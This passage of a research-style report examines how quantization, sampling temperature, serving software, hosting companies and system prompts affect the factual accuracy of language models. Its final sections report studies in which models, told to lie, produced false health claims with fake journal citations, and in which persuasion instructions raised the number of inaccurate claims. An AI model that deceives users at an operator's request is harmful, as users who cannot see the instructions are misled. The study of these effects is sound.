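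That collapse seems more likely to come from a problem specific to the recall test, such as the way this version responded to the prompts, than from GPTQ erasing two thirds of the model's facts. On another of the study's tests, which asks for the first of two linked facts, the same version scored 32%, compared with 35% for the original. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, also tested a 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 14B, which judged 96% of simple true-or-false statements correctly, about the same as the original.

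Very small models lose more accuracy than larger ones. Lee and colleagues quantized models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. On MMLU, 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B lost about 5 points from a score of 45%, which is about a quarter of its lead over random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1 to 2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 1 point or less.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, namely that compression largely preserves factual knowledge. In their tests, 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B kept about 99% of its average score on knowledge benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, however, found that 4-bit versions of the same model answered 4 to 5% fewer recall queries correctly. The difference may come from the type of question. The knowledge benchmarks in *UNICOMP* are multiple-choice and include commonsense tasks, so the model only has to prefer the right answer to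 a few others. In a recall query, the right answer competes with every token the model could produce.

### Weak signals and broken calculations

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that work at 4 bits can fail completely at 2. They mainly compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B compressed with GPTQ. Each prompt named a subject and a relation, and the model had to supply the missing fact. Accuracy declined modestly at 4 bits but fell to zero at 2 bits. When the 4-bit model failed, the right answer was usually still among its top five candidates. The 2-bit model ranked thousands of tokens above the right answer and tended to produce common words such as "the".

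The researchers then replaced the compressed model's activations at the last token of the subject's name with those from the original model. In the early layers of the 4-bit model, this substantially restored the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could still use the original activations. It had little effect on the 2-bit model.

In the 2-bit model, over 30% of the signals that switch neurons on or off had the wrong sign, and the neurons that responded most strongly were largely different from those in the original model. Repairs without retraining helped the 4-bit model but not the 2-bit one. At 4 bits, then, the model often retains a fact but retrieves it less reliably, while at 2 bits the calculation that retrieves it fails.

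Better methods can prevent this collapse. Fu and colleagues tested 2-bit models made with AQLM and an extra tuning step. Llama 3.1 70B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly, compared with 98.0% before compression. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97.2% to 85.1% or 68.5%, depending on the settings. (The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which settings did worse; these figures come from the table.) Judging a statement is easier than recalling an answer, since guessing is right about half the time.

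Extreme compression may damage a model's recall of facts more than its ability to read them in a supplied text. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) describes a model whose weights can take only three values. After a correction for guessing, it kept 85% of its performance on yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, but only 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Such a model might still be useful for finding facts in documents, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule.

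### Are obscure facts the first to go?

A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the year a small museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests such stored facts with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks which strait separates Sicily from mainland Italy, while a very hard one asks when a particular bridge in El Brull, Spain, opened.

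In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B on these questions. Versions with 5 bits or more matched the original, which answered about 47% correctly. Accuracy dropped at 3 bits and fell further at 2. Migdał thinks a good 4-bit version is probably fine and an 8-bit version is a safe choice.

Moderate quantization also preserves more facts than switching to a smaller model. In Migdał's comparison of models, accuracy rises by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. By that trend, a model with a third as many parameters would score nearly 8 points lower. Reducing Qwen3.6 from 16 bits to 5 also shrinks it to about a third of its size, but its accuracy hardly changes.

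Migdał concludes that the most obscure facts disappear first, but this test provides little evidence about the hardest tiers. The original model scored 99.5%, 97.5%, 78.5%, 38%, 10%, 3% and 4% on the seven tiers. With 200 questions per tier, 3% is only six right answers. Any loss must come mostly from the easier tiers, where the model had more right answers to lose.

Other evidence on rarity is mixed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports that the facts known to the fewest models are the first to disappear. But *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a study of three models and eleven compression methods in which accuracy fell by a larger share of its original level on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones. One possible reason is that a model sometimes answers a question about a rare subject correctly by guessing, in which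 case compression has no stored fact to damage.

There is better evidence that quantization can make a model lose text it has memorised word for word. *Bits and Memories* (2026) measured how often models could reproduce passages from their training text exactly. At 8 bits they lost almost nothing. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its memorised passages but just under half of its general ability to predict text. The number of tokens it reproduced before its first mistake in a 32-token passage fell from about 28 to about 12 on average.

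A model that stores as many facts as it can may tolerate little rounding of its weights. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact often enough. Compression to 4 bits reduced this to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The paper also cites evidence that compression does more damage to models with more pretraining. If so, results for older models such as Llama 2 may understate the loss in newer ones.

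### Confidence, abstention and invented names

Quantization can also change which questions a model tries to answer. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) studied this with SQuAD 2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The quantization method GPTQ uses sample texts to estimate which rounding errors matter. With samples from Wikipedia, the share of questions that models treated as answerable shifted by about 23 points. Samples chosen to preserve the model's uncertainty reduced the shift to 10 points. These figures give only the size of the shift, so they don't show whether quantized models abstained too often or too rarely.

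Fu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Llama 3.1 8B gave true responses about 60% of the time at 16 bits, at 4 bits and in one 2-bit version. But the share of informative responses fell from 27% at 16 bits to 23–24% at 4 bits, and rose to 44% in that 2-bit version. An abstention counts as true but uninformative, so the truth score can stay nearly constant even when the model answers more or less often. The share of informative responses is only a rough measure of abstention, though, because at least 12% of the original model's responses were both uninformative and untrue.

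Quantization may also increase fabrication. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined how often models invent software package names when writing installation commands. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits, especially in small models. Package names have to be exactly right, so this task may be unusually sensitive to small errors.

### Deceptive prompts and what a probe can show

*Quantized but Deceptive?* also tested whether quantized models remain truthful under different instructions. Fu and colleagues asked models to label statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" as true or false. They placed one of 18 instructions before the task. Some asked for honesty, some were neutral, and others told the model to lie.

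Truthfulness was mostly stable under the honest and neutral instructions. Under the deceptive ones, both quantized and uncompressed models often gave false answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that quantization makes models easier to mislead, although the paper emphasizes the susceptibility of quantized models. A model that answers falsely when told to lie is also following its instructions, which is different from losing a fact.

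To test whether the models still represented the truth internally, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They used the activations from just before the model answered and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen in training. In the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost always right, both before and after 4-bit compression. They did equally well under honest and deceptive instructions.

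These results show that information about whether a simple statement is true survives compression in a form that a classifier can read, but not that the model uses this information when it chooses an answer. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing the effect, as Zhou and colleagues did in their repair experiment. The probes also used statements that the original model nearly always judged correctly, so they reveal little about obscure facts. A probe might also partly detect how familiar a statement sounds, which is often correlated with whether it is true.

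### Compression and long inputs

The tests of recall and truthfulness used short prompts. *Compress and Forget* (2026) provides indirect evidence about long inputs because it tested whether models could retrieve one item among many similar ones, as long documents often require. Across three open models, 4-bit bitsandbytes compression lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points overall, but by 10 to 13 points when many items had similar meanings. The effect reversed when the competing items were arbitrary.

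Similar passages might be a problem because of how attention is calculated. If the right passage has a relevance score 0.5 higher than a similar wrong one, it receives about 1.6 times as much weight, and a rounding error of 0.5 could erase that lead. The same error would hardly affect a passage with a lead of 10. In the tests of uncompressed models described in the previous section, Chroma also found that similar sentences did more harm in longer inputs. The harm from rounding and the harm from length may therefore add up, but *Compress and Forget* does not measure them together in documents of 100,000 tokens.

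Operators who handle long inputs also have a reason to compress the key-value cache. *RateQuant* (2026) reports that storing the cache of Qwen3-8B uniformly in 4 bits lowered accuracy on MMLU from 62.4% to 58.6%, and on TruthfulQA from 48.2% to 45.6%. A method that gave more bits to the more sensitive parts of the cache recovered most of the loss, reaching 61.8% and 47.8%. Both benchmarks use short questions, and the losses may differ for long documents, where the model reads far more compressed entries.

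### When is 8-bit compression close to harmless?

The evidence that quantization does little harm is strongest for 8-bit weights with uncompressed activations. In the recall tests by Wang and colleagues, this setting lowered scores by at most 0.24 points, and Dutta and colleagues found almost no flips when using GPTQ this way. But Lee and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B fell from 16.5 to 2.8 on GPQA with 8-bit GPTQ weights. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, scored here so that guessing earns about zero. A 4-bit GPTQ version scored 14.0 or higher, so the number of bits alone can't explain the drop.

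The choice of method matters more when activations are also compressed to 8 bits. In the same study, SmoothQuant lowered Llama 3.1 405B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 60.0 to 18.2. The model scored 59.7 with FP8, which also uses 8 bits for both weights and activations, and 59.1 with GPTQ at 4-bit weights. Lee and colleagues found FP8 the most reliable method overall.

An operator can catch failures of this size by asking the original and the compressed model the same few hundred questions. Someone who uses an open model through a hosting company may not be able to make this comparison, because the company chooses the precision and may not disclose it.

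## Do sampling temperature and serving software change the error rate?

Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 typically shifts a model's accuracy by about two percentage points. Moving the model to another kind of chip usually shifts it by less than one. A fault or a restrictive setting in the serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers, can lower accuracy much more, and users often can't see the cause.

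### How temperature changes the choice of a token

A model's final calculation gives each possible next token a score z. The softmax formula, which also produces the attention weights, turns these scores into probabilities. The software first divides every score by the temperature T:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + … + exp(zₙ ÷ T)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model asked when a museum opened might give three possible years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so these become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token.

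| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Second year | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third year | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

If the first year is correct, the top row gives the model's chance of a right answer, and a lower temperature helps. If the second year is correct, the model is right 30% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Asking again at temperature 0 doesn't help, because the model repeats the same wrong year. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the disagreement was at least a sign that it was guessing. At temperature 0, it would probably have given the same wrong date each time, and users would not have had that sign.

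Low temperature still helps on average if the model's most probable answer is right more often than the others. Suppose that, over many questions like this one, each option is right as often as its probability suggests. Temperature 0 then gives 60% right answers, while temperature 1 gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. The gap shrinks as the top answer's probability rises, to about two percentage points at a probability of 0.98.

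A model draws hundreds of tokens to write a long answer, and a single unlikely draw can lead it into a false claim that it then elaborates. Many servers limit this risk with a cutoff called top-p, which discards the least probable tokens before each draw.

### How often temperature 0 wins, and by how much

In his study of questions about documents, Roig ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware (60%), but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

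The count is weak support for that conclusion because it compares one temperature with three others combined. If temperature had no effect, temperature 0 would have the lowest fabrication rate in only about a quarter of the combinations by chance, but it actually had the lowest rate in 47%. The published counts don't show how often each of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 had the lowest rate, so one of those settings might still be a good choice for some models.

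A win by a tenth of a point also counts as much as a win by ten points. At 32K tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and at 200K most gaps were smaller. These figures slightly overstate the effect, since noise alone would create a gap between the highest and lowest of four measurements. A few models were more sensitive to temperature. Accuracy varied by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B at 32K, and by 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at 128K on questions that require combining documents.

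The choice of settings matters even less for fabrication. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate twice, once at the settings that gave the best accuracy and once at those that gave the least fabrication. At 32K, the second rate is lower by a median of only 0.2 points and by at most 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. By comparison, the choice of model changed accuracy by up to 72 points.

### Endless loops

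Temperature 0 has a clearer disadvantage with long inputs. A model sometimes starts repeating a phrase, and each repetition makes the next one more probable. If the probability of continuing the loop at temperature 1 is 0.9 after each repetition, and there is one alternative, the chance that the model is still looping after 20 repetitions is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At temperature 0.5 it is 78%, and at 0 the model never leaves the loop.

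Roig measured loops by counting responses that reached the output length limit. The table shows their share of all responses for five of the most affected models.

| Model | Input | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
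| GLM 4.6 | 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, but its loop rate differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B looped 7 times as often, a difference of 12 points. At 32K, most models had almost no loops at any temperature. The measure may include some answers that were very long but did not loop, but the rates fell steadily as temperature rose in eight of the ten models that Roig lists.

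A looping model gives no usable answer, so loops lower accuracy without necessarily adding false statements. Even rare loops can be a nuisance. GLM 4.7 looped in 0.29% of responses at 128K and temperature 0, and Roig calculates that this rate would cause about 640 failed queries a month at a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day.

### Exams and other tasks

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), an earlier experiment, found no significant effect of temperature on accuracy. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts at each question. The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.40). Eight other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, also showed no significant differences on a 100-question version.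 Most of the exams test reasoning, but the result was the same for medical questions, which depend more on recalled facts.

A model's score on a question, over its ten attempts, was usually close to either zero or ten, which helps explain this. On such questions one answer, right or wrong, is much more likely than the others, so a moderate change in temperature rarely changes the model's answer.

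The experiment can't rule out a small effect. Accuracy declined gradually with temperature in most of the models, and 100 questions are too few to detect a change of two points. The statistical test also treated the answers at each temperature as if they came from different questions, which made it less sensitive. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

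Small models are more sensitive to temperature than large ones. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on six abilities at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. Summarization scores varied by up to 154% (relative) for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but by at most 4% for models with 40 to 80 billion. The large models still varied by up to 22% in following instructions and 77% in translation. Much of this variation comes from temperatures that few operators would use. None of the six tests measures factual recall, and the summarization score measures overlap with a reference summary, so a false sentence can still add to it.

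The effect is also easy to confuse with noise on a small benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across several prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much.

### Which models still accept a temperature

Users of many recent reasoning models can no longer choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting from their requests whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. Developers can set a temperature for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only when they turn reasoning off.

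Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out of requests, and some values produce an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only allowed value.

Google strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, which agrees with Roig's measurements on open models. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, Schmalbach reports that these two later releases ignore the setting. A program written for an older model can therefore set the temperature to 0 and get randomly sampled answers without any error message.

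Anyone who runs an open model can still set the temperature freely. For the closed models, a tester has to ask each question several times to learn how much the answers vary.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Even at temperature 0, the same request may produce different text. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

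A language model's answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. For speed, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Many engineers attribute such variation to the parallel processors in a graphics chip, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this explanation for ordinary use of language models, because the calculations that produce a token give exactly the same result whenever the inputs and the batch are the same.

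As with quantization, rounding changes the text only if two tokens are almost tied. But once the model has chosen a different token, everything it writes afterwards has a different context. For "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

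Both versions are true, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse. The experiment didn't count errors. When rounding does change a stated fact, it should make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, with little effect on total accuracy. The practical problem is in testing, because a single run at temperature 0 is still only a sample of the answers the model could give.

The variation is avoidable. He rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new calculations raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

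### Different chips and software versions

Different chips also add numbers in different orders, but this has little effect on average accuracy. Roig ran seven models at 32K tokens and temperature 0 on both Nvidia H200 and AMD MI300X chips, and accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points. In the six models where he compared the two effects, changing the temperature on one kind of chip had 1.3 to 9.4 times the effect of changing the chip. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points between the two kinds of chip, close to the difference he found between two servers with the same chips. A smaller set of tests on Intel's Gaudi3 chips, at temperature 1, gave similar results. The largest gap was 1.45 points, for a small Llama model.

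DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. At 32K, its fabrication rate on the Nvidia servers rose from 6.35% to 8.43% as the temperature increased, while on the AMD servers it was 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Accuracy was only 2 to 3 points lower on the AMD servers, so someone who checked accuracy alone could easily have missed that the fabrication rate was roughly double. At 128K, the AMD servers behaved normally.

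Roig suspects that the software caused the difference. Both systems used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, but the AMD version was about two months older. In earlier work, he had seen DeepSeek V3.1 do worse on Nvidia chips instead, and that difference disappeared when he used matching versions. He did not repeat the new comparison with matching versions, so his explanation is plausible but untested. The error rate was also identical at three temperatures, which could mean the server ignored the temperature setting, but that alone wouldn't explain why the rate was so high.

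### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Software faults can also affect a model that millions of people use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of a million tokens. When it began on August 5, it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers then increased that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same servers, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

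The second fault, from August 25, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

The third fault affected the choice of the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. In the museum example, dropping the most probable year would make the model answer with the second, however probable the first had been. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper fix, and this exposed another fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, that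 method occasionally picked entirely wrong tokens, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problems may also have been hard to detect when they affected few requests. Suppose a model normally gets 20% of questions wrong, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes the model fail on all of them. The overall error rate rises by only 0.64 percentage points, and by Miller's formula a test would need about 62,000 questions in each group to detect this reliably. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, about 180 questions in each group would be enough, but only if they went through the same faulty routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

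The company published the share of requests affected but not the error rates, so we don't know how many false statements the faults caused. It also said that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

### One open model at fifteen hosting companies

Anyone can host an open model, and hosts make different choices about speed and cost. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host's version of a model with Artificial Analysis's own installation, which is set up as the developer recommends. A score of 100% means that the host's version matches that installation.

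By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored within 4 points of the reference. The lowest scores were 78% for Google Vertex, 81% for Together AI and 90% for Groq, and the highest was 104% for Amazon Bedrock.

These figures do not measure false statements. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to three tests: calling tools correctly, answering very hard academic questions, and reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens. Each result is a percentage of the reference result, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that 22% of the answers were wrong. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference, which would lower their overall score to about 86% even if they matched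 the reference on the other two tests.

Many of the losses come from hosts' limits and formatting rather than changes to the model's weights. Artificial Analysis found that some hosts cut off responses before the model finished reasoning. On the hard academic questions, the strictest hosts of another open model, GLM-5.2, scored at most half the reference result. Other hosts parsed the model's tool calls incorrectly, shortened long inputs, or produced far less reasoning at the same setting. The lowest-scoring hosts of both models produced about half as many tokens as the reference. Most hosts of a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the reference.

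These faults probably affect factual reliability in different ways. A response that stops halfway contains no final answer. A model that reasons less may give a complete answer that is wrong, and a model whose search request fails may have to answer from memory.

Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and likewise concluded that the choice of host is the largest source of variation in their test scores. The faults it found included empty replies, output limits lower than advertised, and timeouts. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss did equally well at all three reasoning levels because the setting was lost between an intermediary service and Bedrock. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which suits a comparison of hosts but exaggerates how often the model itself was wrong. Hosts did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3.

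Hosts also fix their faults over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier comparison by Artificial Analysis, soon after the release of gpt-oss-120b, in which results on a mathematics exam varied surprisingly between hosts. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (Durner) reports that Amazon Bedrock was then 6.3 points behind the leading host on GPQA-Diamond. Fifteen months later, Bedrock had the highest score in the newer index, which uses different tests.

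## Can a system prompt make a model less truthful?

A system prompt can make a model much less accurate, even when the operator doesn't intend it. Asking one model for short answers lowered its resistance to false premises from 84% to 64%. When researchers told another model to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model not to invent answers can reduce fabrication, but some models then fail to report facts that are in the text.

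### How an operator's instructions reach the model

The operator is the business or developer that builds a product on a language model. Its software puts the system prompt at the start of the context and the user's message after it, with markers that show where each begins. Users usually don't see the system prompt. The model processes everything as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its calculations forces it to follow one part over another, so it has to learn from training that the operator's instructions take priority.

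*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2026) tested how well six older models had learned to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message. It used 1,200 prompts in which the two made incompatible demands, such as an answer entirely in English and an answer entirely in French. When given only one demand, the models complied 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, they followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of responses on average, depending on the model.

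Few users explicitly ask for accuracy, so an operator's instruction to be brief rarely contradicts such a request, but it can still conflict with accuracy. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for being right, and usually the same answer does both. The two aims conflict when the operator's instruction discourages the most accurate response, such as a long correction or an admission that the model doesn't know.

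### Short answers to questions with false premises

The best-known test of how brevity affects truthfulness is Phare, a benchmark from Giskard, which sells AI-testing software. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish, generated from satirical websites such as The Onion. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but the paper's example of a bad answer describes a secret agreement under which Italy would send its Carabinieri.

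The instructions asked for a short answer in 446 of the prompts and were neutral or absent in the other 430. Three language models judged each response by majority vote. Eleven of the 17 models tested did significantly worse when asked to be brief.

PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 64%, one of the largest drops on Giskard's chart. GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%.

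These scores measure something narrower than accuracy. Some questions are reasonable and only the satirical answer is false, as in a joke that yoga is the second most common cause of death. For these questions, the judges accepted any answer except the joke, even a wrong one. Phare also contains 679 ordinary questions from news sites and Wikipedia, but the published comparison of short and neutral prompts covers only the satirical material. The effect of asking for short answers could be much smaller on ordinary questions.

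Operators may also ask a model to be agreeable. Phare doesn't test that instruction, but it does vary how sure the user sounds about a false claim. A confident user made ten of the 17 models significantly less likely to reject the claim, by up to 15%. An operator can't assume that a model that resists this pressure will also stay accurate when told to be brief, or the reverse, because the two problems often affected different models. All three Claude models did significantly worse with short answers but showed no significant effect of the user's tone, while GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

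The first round of Phare left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Giskard added them in a second round, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but had no statistical advantage when the false premise was built into the question. Giskard's account of this round gives no separate results for short answers, so it doesn't show whether these newer models are as sensitive to brevity as GPT-4o was.

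### Does a correction need more room?

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes the effect to the length of a good rebuttal. On this account, a model that must be brief has no room to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right information, so it can only invent a short answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful. Giskard did not test this explanation.

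Brevity does not force a model to accept a false premise. One of Phare's examples asks for the name of the first canine president of the United States. The judges accept a reply that the model isn't aware of any such president, which takes about as many words as a made-up name and breed. Six of the 17 models also showed no significant loss under the same brevity limits.

Other explanations fit the results at least as well. An instruction to answer in a few words may imply that a short answer exists, as in a trivia quiz, where a question is nearly always followed by a name or a date. A longer response may also help the model detect the problem, because describing the supposed event first may expose details that don't fit before the model gives an answer.

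A tester could separate these explanations by asking for short answers but adding that a few words are enough to reject a false premise. If the model only lacked an instruction allowing it to reject the question, most of the loss of truthfulness should disappear. If it needs to write more to detect the error, the loss should remain, except perhaps in models that reason before they answer.

### Instructions to persuade

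Asking for more information can lower accuracy too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults to adopt an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Each conversation used one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. One told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, others recommended techniques such as storytelling, and a basic version just asked it to be persuasive.

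A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated about 467,000 claims for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate:

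| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The models also made more claims under this instruction, so the number of false statements rose proportionally more than the error rate. GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. That works out to over nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

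One possible reason is that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. If its first 10 claims are accurate 78% of the time, as under the other instructions, the remaining 15 must be accurate only about 51% of the time for all 25 to average 62%. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they discouraged GPT-5-mini from abstaining. It answered few of the extra questions correctly.

All eight sets of instructions asked the model to persuade, so 78% doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy when it explains an issue neutrally. The comparison shows how much one way of persuading reduced accuracy relative to the others.

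The researchers also tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of making so many claims. The instruction to use evidence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than those 2.5 points.

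### Instructions to give false answers

Deceptive instructions had a much larger effect in a medical study. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with system prompts that told them to answer health questions incorrectly and in an authoritative, scientific tone. Each model answered ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers contained disinformation. This included all 20 answers from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta, and 8 of the 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

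The false answers included claims that vaccines cause autism, that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reports that the answers came with fake citations attributed to real medical journals. Users of such a chatbot would see the answers but not the instructions that produced them.

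The study measures how often a model refuses instructions to give false answers, so the 88% is not an error rate in the same sense as the other figures. The models could presumably have answered most of these questions correctly, but they were following instructions, like the compressed models that Fu and colleagues told to lie. The result is clear for the four models that never refused. Claude's rate is much less certain, because 20 answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

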